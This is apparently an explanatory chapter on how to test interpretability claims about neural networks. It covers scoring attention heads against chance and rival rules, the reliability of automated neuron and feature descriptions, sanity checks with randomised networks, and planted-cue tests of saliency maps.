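For the constructed head, a hit means that the largest noun weight in the pronoun's row falls on the noun the pronoun refers to. This definition leaves some details open. Models often split a word into several tokens, so Clark and colleagues summed the attention to a split word's tokens and averaged the attention from them. Voita and colleagues counted a hit if the most attended token was anywhere in the right noun phrase, so attention on "my" in "my heart" was enough.

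A researcher who has seen the results can adjust what counts as a correct link until the score looks good. In phrases with a possessive "'s", one of BERT's heads consistently linked the "'s" where the standard grammatical labels link a different word. Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct and reported doing so. The adjustment is reasonable, but a definition fitted to one set of sentences should be tested on different sentences.

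The chance rate depends on the number of candidates. With three nouns, it is 1/3. If the number varies, it is the average of 1 divided by the number of nouns, and sentences with a single noun raise it. In the study by Voita and colleagues, a noun picked at random matched the reference program for 69% of the "it" examples, as often as the model's attention did. A reader who saw only attention's 69% could not tell that it was no better than chance. Without the single-noun sentences, the random pick matched in only 40% of cases, well below attention.

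### The constructed head on 400 new pronouns

Suppose the researcher draws 400 pronouns from news reports that played no part in the search, each with three nouns before it. Like the head itself, the results are made up. The head scores 232 hits, a rate of 58%. An approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.58 and n = 400 pronouns, the margin is 0.048, so the interval runs from about 53% to 63%. The whole interval is far above the 33% expected by chance, so the pattern in the head's five heatmaps was not just luck. With 100 pronouns, the margin would have been twice as large.

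The formula treats the pronouns as independent. If the 400 came from only 20 articles, with the same few people and objects recurring in each, they would carry less information than 400 pronouns from separate articles, and the true margin would be wider.

The best rival rule, picking the nearest noun, is right for 250 pronouns, or 62.5%. The head and the rule were tested on the same pronouns, so the comparison depends on the cases where only one of them is right. The rule alone is right for 63 pronouns and the head alone for 45. The difference is 18 pronouns, or 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.6 points in the rule's favour to 0.6 points in the head's. The head may be no worse than the rule, but there is no evidence here that it is better.

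Splitting the test set by whether the nearest noun is right shows more than either total.

| Sentences | Number | Hits by the head | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun is right | 250 | 187 | 75% |
| Nearest noun is wrong | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| All | 400 | 232 | 58% |

In the 150 sentences where the nearest noun is wrong, the 95% interval is about 23% to 37%, which is no better than chance. Only these sentences can distinguish reference from the nearest-noun rule.

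The split also shows how much the overall rate depends on the test set. The same head would score about 70% overall if the nearest noun were right in 90% of the sentences, and about 34% if it were right in only 10%. The model is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to report the two rates separately and to include enough sentences where the nearest noun is wrong. Reducing the margin of error on those sentences to 5 percentage points would take about 320 of them, or about 860 sentences in total with the present mix.

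### What the count refutes

The caption stated that the head links pronouns to the nouns they refer to. A head that did this in general would also do it when another noun stood closer, but this one doesn't. The concept claim therefore fails, at least for English news reports with three nouns before the pronoun. The pattern claim also fails if the researcher had set the threshold at beating the best rival rule. The weaker claim that the largest noun weight falls on the right noun more often than chance still holds.

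Replacing the old caption with "this head attends to the nearest noun" would be a mistake. The head picked the nearest noun in only 75% of the sentences where that noun was right. If it had also picked the nearest noun in 75% of the other sentences, and split the rest evenly between the remaining two nouns, it would have picked the right noun in about 19 of them instead of 45. So something else may also influence the head, such as a pull towards the subject or a weak effect of reference, or the head may attend less to nearby nouns in those sentences.

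Counting where the 105 misses fell would narrow this down. If they are spread evenly over the two wrong nouns, the head's attention in these sentences looks random. If nearly all of them fell on the nearest noun, then when the head didn't attend to that noun, it usually attended to the right one. To find out why, the researcher would need sentences in which reference and the subject rule predict different nouns. A mixture of tendencies is plausible, since Trinley and colleagues found that several at once influence how ten language models fill in pronouns.

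The count also tests only this head. Another head may link pronouns to nouns, and the activations at the pronoun may contain the answer even though this head's weights do not show it. A high hit rate would not have shown whether the model needs the head, either. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), many heads attended strongly to a relation that matters for the translation, but forcing nearly all of their attention onto it did not make the translations more accurate.

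Voita and colleagues' translation model did better on a similar split. The standard program was wrong on 23% of the examples people had labelled, and the attention was right on most of these (19% of all the labelled examples). If the attention had only followed the same cues as the program, it would have failed on most of them too.

### When to correct for the number of heads

The researcher chose this head from 144, so its score on the search set has to meet a stricter standard. If the search set had 20 sentences, the best of 144 heads that hit only by chance would probably score at least 12 hits, or 60%. The same head would score about 33% on the test set, because luck on the search set has no effect there. The researcher computes a single rate on the test set, for a head chosen without looking at those sentences, so the ordinary interval applies however many heads, scores and relations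 the researcher tried beforehand.

A correction is needed when the researcher uses the test set to help decide what to report. Suppose the researcher scores all 144 heads on the 400 test pronouns. A single guessing head has about a 5% chance of reaching 37%, so about seven of 144 guessing heads would reach that mark by chance. Dividing the 5% by 144, known as the Bonferroni correction, raises the mark to about 41%. With 400 pronouns, this is a small increase, and a rate of 58% would still pass easily.

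If the researcher notices after the test that the head does well on "she" and wants to limit the caption to that pronoun, the narrower caption is a new hypothesis. The researcher needs to test it on new sentences or correct for all the subgroups that might have looked good.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) compared every head's attention to one kind of word with its attention to others, at many points during training. For the smallest model, with 24 heads and 154 saved versions, that makes 3,696 tests, and about 185 of them would come out positive at the 5% level even if no head had any preference. Rivière and Trott had good reason to correct for this, and they used a false-discovery-rate correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. It is less strict than Bonferroni and suits a search for candidates.

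### Comparing heads with fixed distances

Many grammatical relations usually hold between words a certain distance apart, so a head that always attends one word to the right can appear to track grammar. In 2019, Clark and colleagues scored BERT's heads against rules that always pick the word at a fixed distance. As with pronouns, they treated the word a head attended to most as its prediction, and checked it against grammatical labels for *Wall Street Journal* articles. For each relation, they reported the scores of the best head and the best fixed distance.

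| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Object to its verb ("read the *book*") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Article to its noun ("*the* book") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Particle to its verb ("give *up*") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("*stock* market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head's 99.1% score for particles is the highest, but it is weaker evidence than the 86.8% for objects because it improves much less on a simple rule. Always picking the word just before the particle is already right 91.4% of the time. For nouns that modify nouns, the head does no better than such a rule.

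Clark and colleagues chose the best heads and the best distances on the same data they used to score them. They also scored each head in both directions, which gives 288 candidates per relation. Choosing the best candidates and distances this way could by itself produce a lead of 0.2 points, but not one of 47. Beating a fixed distance also doesn't rule out other rules. For pronouns, the nearest-mention rule reached only 29%, but requiring the same main word raised that to 47% with little added complexity.

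Later that year, Htut, Phang and Bordia reached a similar result for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019). Some heads recovered single relations significantly better than the baselines, but no head recovered the whole structure of sentences significantly better than a trivial rule. A caption about one relation therefore doesn't support a claim that a head "knows grammar".

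Researchers still use the most-attended-word score. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) adapts it to models like GPT-2 to study words such as "the" and "of", and selects the highest-scoring head for each category of a grammar test. Because each head is selected for its high score, the score needs to be measured again on new inputs before it can be used to describe the head.

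Rivière and Trott's recent study takes the comparison with fixed distances a step further. They looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, one head in the third layer put an average weight of 0.76 on the word that determines the meaning. But in all of these sentences that word came immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word, whatever it is, would have scored just as well.

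They first subtracted each head's average attention to any previous word. Two heads in the third layer still showed extra attention to the informative word at some point in training, but only the head with the weight of 0.76 did so at the end of training. Then, in 310 sentences, they moved the informative word away from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head that had passed the subtraction test now attended mostly to "of", while the other head kept attending to "friendly".

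The subtraction was misleading because a head can attend to the previous word everywhere and still do so more strongly before a noun. Moving the word made the two rules give different predictions, which subtracting an average could not do. In a larger Pythia model with 384 heads, several heads passed this test, and some also attended to the informative word when it was a verb or a noun elsewhere in the sentence. Rivière and Trott didn't test nouns with only one meaning, such as "pork" in "marinated pork", so these heads may pick out words that describe or accompany any noun, ambiguous or not.

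The score can also include the comparison. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) divides the attention a head gives a position by that head's average attention to positions at about the same distance, leaving out attention sinks. A score of 1 means the head shows no preference for that position beyond the effect of distance. Across 1,024 heads, the average score was 1.7 for positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token, and 3.8 when the token before it matched too. Distance can't explain that increase, but a preference for repeated wording can, so the result doesn't show that the heads respond to meaning.

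### Predicting responses from a description

Researchers can check a verbal description of a unit, such as "last names", in a similar way. A language model uses the description to predict the unit's activations on unseen texts. The score is how well those predictions match the real activations, rather than a hit rate.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 described each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and a model then used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at every token. Each description's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations. They reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. They acknowledged that a high-scoring description could still do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it captures only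 a correlation.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version of the procedure with these steps:

1. They recorded a feature's activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and showed GPT-4 five of them, from which it wrote a description.
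3. GPT-3.5 read the description and estimated the activations on ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five drawn at random.
4. They correlated the estimates with the real activations.

The paper's examples are the first five features in an arbitrary order, so they were not hand-picked. The description "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means that it was worse for prediction than having no description.

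### Strong and random test texts

Mixing strong and random fragments is a compromise. A feature may respond to one text in ten thousand, so ten random fragments will usually contain no strong response, leaving little to predict. But if half the fragments are chosen for their strong responses, the task is mostly to tell very strong responses from almost none. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores were much lower. Their features still did better than the alternatives they tested, especially in the early layers, so the choice of fragments had inflated the scores but did not account for the whole advantage.

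Random texts are also poor at exposing a description that is too broad, as the research group EleutherAI points out. Suppose a feature responds only to guitars, but its description is "musical instruments", and 1% of texts mention an instrument. A test with ten guitar texts and ten random texts that the feature doesn't respond to would give the description an expected accuracy of 99.5%. If those ten random texts were replaced with texts about pianos and violins, the accuracy would be 50%. For the constructed head, the 150 sentences in which the nearest noun is wrong serve the same purpose as the piano and violin texts.

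Testing only on strong responses hides the opposite fault. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the estimate of activation strength with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model judges whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. They scored each of more than 500 features on 100 texts that did not activate it and 100 that did, with ten of the latter from each tenth of the range of activations.

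Descriptions written from the strongest examples were good at excluding texts that drew no response, but they missed many that drew a weak one. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of response strengths caught more of the weak responses but were sometimes too broad. Testing only on the strongest responses would have hidden this difference. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to OpenAI's descriptions, requiring a neuron to respond to every text that fits its description and to no others. Error rates were high even for the descriptions to which GPT-4's method assigned the most confidence.

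A good score is also only limited evidence about a feature, and features of randomised networks can get one too. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and ranked them by average description score and by how well their features could steer a model, meaning how well amplifying the features changed its output in an intended way. The two rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's τ = 0.30), and the agreement disappeared among the features with the strongest effect on the model's next word.

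### A sparse model and its dense counterparts

Description scores are most useful for comparing models under the same procedure. In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer pass on a value at any token, which should push each neuron to specialise. The dense models have no such limit.

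They sampled 100 neurons from each model at random. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top-activating texts, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active on each of 20 other texts. The neuron was active on ten of these and silent on the other ten, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
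| Dense model that predicts text equally well | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense model of equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The models that score 0.866 and 0.565 differ in width as well as sparsity, since the smallest dense model has far fewer neurons. The dense model of equal width is a better comparison for the effect of sparsity, and the gap there is still 0.2. Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model as 43% better than the equally capable dense one, but that percentage is measured from zero rather than from chance. The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance and the dense one 0.105, more than a threefold difference.

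The test favoured strong responses, because the researchers sampled active texts in proportion to the neuron's activation. All the models started from the same random seed, so the intervals reflect the choice of neurons but not the variation between training runs. Twenty texts are too few to judge a single neuron, because its score would have a margin of about 15 points either way if its true accuracy were 0.87.

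### How much the procedure affects the score

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in description scores comes from the features and how much from the procedure. Besides finding that the top ten features changed from draw to draw, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

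Variation within a feature is how much its score changes when someone repeats the procedure with one choice changed. A value near 1 means the scores mostly reflect stable differences between features, and a value near 0 means they reflect almost none. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. Simulation is the correlation score of Bills and colleagues, and purity measures whether the strongest responses all fit the description.

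| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

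Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. By that standard, every score did poorly when new texts were drawn. Disagreement between text collections is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in Wikipedia articles than in computer code. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where that explanation is less likely.

Fuzzing did badly throughout, even when only the wording changed. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection. Both findings can be true because they come from different models and procedures, but together they are a reason not to rely on fuzzing alone.

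For all four scores and both models, the choices in the procedure together accounted for more of the variation than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate. The study used 100 to 267 features per condition, one layer of each model, and the same scoring model throughout. The descriptions stayed similar while their scores changed, so comparing the descriptions did not reveal the variation in scores.

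Average scores vary less between texts than the scores of individual features, because the features' ups and downs partly cancel. Across four text collections, the average detection score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.655 to 0.688. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that resembles detection, and found a gap of 0.2 between models of equal width, about six times that range. The choice of texts is therefore unlikely to explain their gap, though it could easily explain a difference of 0.02 between two papers.

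Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several random draws before interpreting any score. They ask for an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and for the top features in different draws to overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. They call this a minimum for comparing scores, since a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

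## Checking heatmaps on networks whose contents are known

A heatmap or a description score can be perfectly repeatable and still be unrelated to what the model has learned. Researchers can test for this by running the method on a network when they already know what it has learned. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so any sign of a learned concept must come from something other than learning. If researchers have trained a network to rely on a planted cue, such as a white square in the corner of some photographs, a good heatmap should highlight that cue.

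### Replacing learned parameters with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) popularised the check with random parameters in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the parameters of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and ending at the input. After each step, they computed new saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. In a second series, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

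If the map for a photograph of a bird stays the same when the network's parameters are replaced with random values, the map can't depend on what the network learned. It therefore can't help explain why the trained network makes a mistake.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several scores. They computed a rank correlation twice, once with the signs of the values and once without. Two other scores, from image processing, compare local structure and the directions of edges.

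| Method | What it computes | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes with each pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | A class activation map from the last grid of features | The map changes |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
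| Integrated gradients | Gradients between a blank image and the photograph, added up and multiplied by the pixel values | Looks similar, but the signed rank correlation falls to zero |

Integrated gradients show why comparing heatmaps by eye is risky. The outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the heatmaps' absolute values reflected this similarity. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

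The difference comes from the multiplication by pixel values. The table shows the brightness of four made-up pixels, two black and two bright, multiplied by two sets of random gradients.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient A | Product A | Gradient B | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.7 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.60 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

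Both products are zero at the black pixels and large at the bright ones, so heatmaps of their absolute values both show the shape in the photograph. The rank correlation between the products is 0.78 without signs and −1 with them. Over many random draws, the signed correlation would average zero.

Guided Backprop produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why an untrained network can act like an edge detector. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filters around it are active. These filters are all in the same state in an evenly coloured area, so the map is flat there, but their states differ at an edge, so the map changes. A viewer who sees the crisp outline of a bird in the map may credit the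 network with recognising the bird, although the outline comes from the photograph.

### Shuffling the labels

A fully trained network can also have learned nothing true about its subject. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the digit and clothing images, then trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing.

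The gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backprop changed too, but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Integrated gradients changed mainly in sign and kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had not learned to connect a digit's shape with its name.

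Failing these checks is stronger evidence against a method than passing them is in its favor. A program that used the parameters only to seed a random-number generator would produce a different map for every network and pass both. Grad-CAM passed, yet in the study of silicon wafers it gave nearly the same blob for all nine classes. Adebayo and colleagues presented the checks as a way to rule out a method for a particular task, not as a final verdict on existing methods.

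### Whether the result depends on the images

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the images could have produced the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may do so too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sound. They suspected a similar effect in ImageNet photographs, which often show a single object in the centre.

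They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is in the picture:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which ones were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a fixed group of five categories. It reached about 77% accuracy.

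Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks on all three tasks. For the pair with the espresso, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backprop, and that it may be too weak to rank methods. They accepted the principle behind it, that a map can't explain a model it doesn't depend on.

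They judged example maps from two methods by eye and didn't repeat the test with shuffled labels. Those examples are enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backprop maps don't depend on the network. But the original finding still matters to anyone who prints Guided Backprop maps of single, centred objects, because readers can't tell from such a figure whether the network was trained or random.

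A researcher should therefore run the check both on images like the one in the figure and on images that contain something the network should ignore. The second kind serves the same purpose as the 150 sentences in which the nearest noun was wrong.

### How many randomised networks to use

Comparing one trained network with one random network leaves room for luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher picks a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a hit rate, and computes it for the trained network. Then the researcher makes B randomised networks, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

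p = (1 + number of randomised results at least as large) / (B + 1)

The 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of B + 1 similar networks, each equally likely to rank first. With 20 randomised networks, the trained one would then have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first.

| Randomised networks (B) | Results at least as large | p |
|---|---|---|
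| 20 | 0 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| 20 | 1 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 |
| 100 | 4 | 5/101 ≈ 0.0495 |
| 100 | 5 | 6/101 ≈ 0.059 |

Twenty networks are just enough to bring p below the usual limit of 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network. With 100, p stays below 0.05 if up to four match it. The test limits false alarms correctly for any B, and a larger B allows smaller values of p.

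For the constructed head, repeating the whole analysis means repeating the search. In each randomised copy, the researcher would look through all 144 heads, pick the best one on the search set and count its hits on the 400 test pronouns. Using the same position in every copy, such as the third head of the fifth layer, would be unfair because only the trained model would benefit from a search.

If none of 100 randomised copies reached the head's 58%, the p-value of 0.0099 would show that training had produced the pattern, but not what the pattern is. A head that had learned to attend to the nearest noun would pass this test just as easily, so the head still needs to be compared with rival rules.

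### What each kind of randomisation rules out

A researcher can randomise a network in several ways, each preserving different properties of the original. If the result disappears in the randomised network, the preserved properties were not enough to produce it.

| Comparison network | What stays in place | What can't explain the result if it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters random | The network's design and the inputs | Design and inputs alone |
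| All parameters random except the word vectors at the input | Also the learned word vectors | Information that the word vectors already contain |
| One layer random | All other layers | The other layers alone |
| A partly trained copy | Design, inputs and the early part of training | What the network learns early on |
| Activations rotated at random | Lengths of the activation vectors and angles between them | Patterns that would appear along any direction |
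| Trained on shuffled labels | The images and the process of fitting them | Memorising without a true link between image and label |

The rotation tests claims about single units. It mixes the entries of each activation vector but preserves the distances and angles between vectors. If the units look equally meaningful afterwards, the original ones were not special. The BERT comparison was of this kind, and random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did.

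*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of these comparisons take little compute even for large models, because randomising a layer or rotating activations requires no new training. Shuffling a network's training labels does require new training, which is a good reason to use that comparison mainly for small networks.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

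A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as features. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up these directions, each scaled by its feature's activity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of those models. In some copies they redrew every parameter, and in others they kept the word vectors and redrew the rest, drawing values with the same mean and variance as the learned ones. They also trained autoencoders on the models as they were before any training.

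They then used fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, to score descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, they ran the trained model with each word's vector replaced by fresh noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores for just any set of features.

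A transformer with random weights still carries information about which word is at each position. An autoencoder can use this to form a feature that responds to a single word, which is easy to describe. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things, but it stayed low in randomised models. The description score did not reflect this effect of training.

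The size of the gap depends on the model and the data. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored clearly lower than the trained ones, and earlier work found a clear gap for single-layer transformers. Autoencoders also extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones on chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare.

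### Autoencoders that are themselves partly random

Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and restrict what the autoencoder may learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), mainly with activations from Gemma 2 2B. Three of them later wrote *Sparse Transformer*.

They used three baselines. The first froze the decoder's random directions, and the second froze the random encoder. The third let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives their main comparison.

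| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, as accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |

If an autoencoder with nearly random directions scores 0.87, a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that a fully trained one has found the model's own concepts. The result for predicting concepts arises because these autoencoders have 73,728 features, so some will match almost any concept by chance, much as some of 144 random heads match five sentences.

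The close results come mostly from the baseline whose directions could move. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine close to 0, so a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point is still relatively near it. But that direction can also have a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, which training can set freely. The rest of that autoencoder learned normally, so it is fair to call this baseline only partly random.

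The stricter baselines did worse on several measures. They reproduced 0.58 and 0.60 of the variation, and their editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.63. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So learning affects the scores, but they don't separate a fully trained autoencoder from one that has learned under a severe restriction, which is a problem when papers use them to rank designs that differ by a few hundredths.

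### Measures that do separate them

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) presents two measures that pass a check of this kind. The study uses image models and concepts that people have labelled in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing.

MATCHScore matches each label with the features whose activity best agrees with it. It allows several features per concept, because an autoencoder may divide "striped belly" between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. TAPAScore then tests the matched features on pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. For instance, an image generator turned a bird's plain belly into a striped one but kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. The features for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. A score of zero means they don't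 respond consistently.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero in both comparisons, and MATCHScore fell clearly. Of three older measures, one hardly changed. Another separated the conditions on everyday scenes but not on bird photographs. The third, which compares how images cluster before and after the autoencoder, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

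The new measures probably succeed because they test something narrower. A description score is high when a feature fits some description that a language model wrote after seeing it respond. TAPAScore starts with a chosen concept and changes only that. Someone has to label the concepts, so the measures can't evaluate a feature whose concept nobody has labelled. Klotz and colleagues also didn't test the partly random baselines from February, which are harder to distinguish from trained autoencoders than an untrained one is.

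MATCHScore alone can mislead. An untrained autoencoder scores better with more features because more of them match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score when they compare sizes. Even after the subtraction, one design's MATCHScore on the bird photographs kept improving as they added features, up to 2,048, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Its features agreed better with the labels but responded less reliably when the labelled property changed.

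### Planting something to find

Random networks can reveal when a method finds concepts where there are none, but a researcher needs a network with known contents to test whether the method finds concepts that are present.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up known features, about 20 at a time out of 3,200, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them, each with the right number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another. This makes the task simpler, so the low figures are more striking.

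Planting a cue takes more care with a real image classifier, because the network may not use it. Suppose a hospital's X-rays carry a timestamp whenever the patient has cancer. A network trained on them might use the timestamp, or it might use only the tumours. If it uses only the tumours, a heatmap that leaves out the timestamp is correct, and a researcher would be wrong to count it as a failure.

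Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test with dogs and birds on planted backgrounds. A network could classify those pictures accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone. Their own procedure first weakens the link between the picture and its label:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, no network can then expect to be right more often than r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, from the original content of the pictures.
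2. Add the cue to every picture whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new pictures. If it is clearly above the limit, the network must be using the cue.
4. Add up the sizes of all values in the heatmap and calculate the share inside the area that the cue changes.

When r = 0.5, the labels are random and only the cue predicts them. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must rely almost entirely on the cue, so the share should be close to 100%.

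Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on photographs of similar bird species. The cue was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They tested five methods on the about 70 networks that reached more than 95% accuracy.

| Method and cue | Average share of the picture that the cue covers | Average share of the heatmap in that area |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% |
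| SHAP, blurring | 36% | 47% |
| SHAP, all cues | 40% | 69% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% |
| All five methods, blurring | 36% | 45% |

A heatmap of random values would put about 36% of its total into an area covering 36% of the picture, so the result for blurring is not much better than random. The five methods included the gradient and Grad-CAM, which had both passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a map can depend on the network's parameters and still miss most of what the network relies on.

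Zhou and colleagues also planted a cue in beer reviews by labelling them at random, then changing every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The share varied in ten more training runs and averaged 10.3% over all 11. It may be low because information mixes between neighbouring positions, but the heatmap would still mislead a reader who took it to show which words mattered.

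### A white square in the corner

In a small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (September 2026), Birchfield trained one network to tell cats from cars on ordinary photographs. He trained another on the same photographs after adding a cue, a white square five pixels wide, to the top left corner of every car photograph. According to the preface, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the book from online course notes.

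| Network | Accuracy without the marker | Accuracy with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The network trained with the marker had learned a shortcut. Its accuracy fell by 35 points when the square was missing, which is direct evidence that it relied on the square. Birchfield then checked how often a heatmap's highest point fell inside the square's area.

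| Network and pictures | Saliency map | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs, marked pictures | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, marked pictures | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, clean pictures | 56% | 92% |

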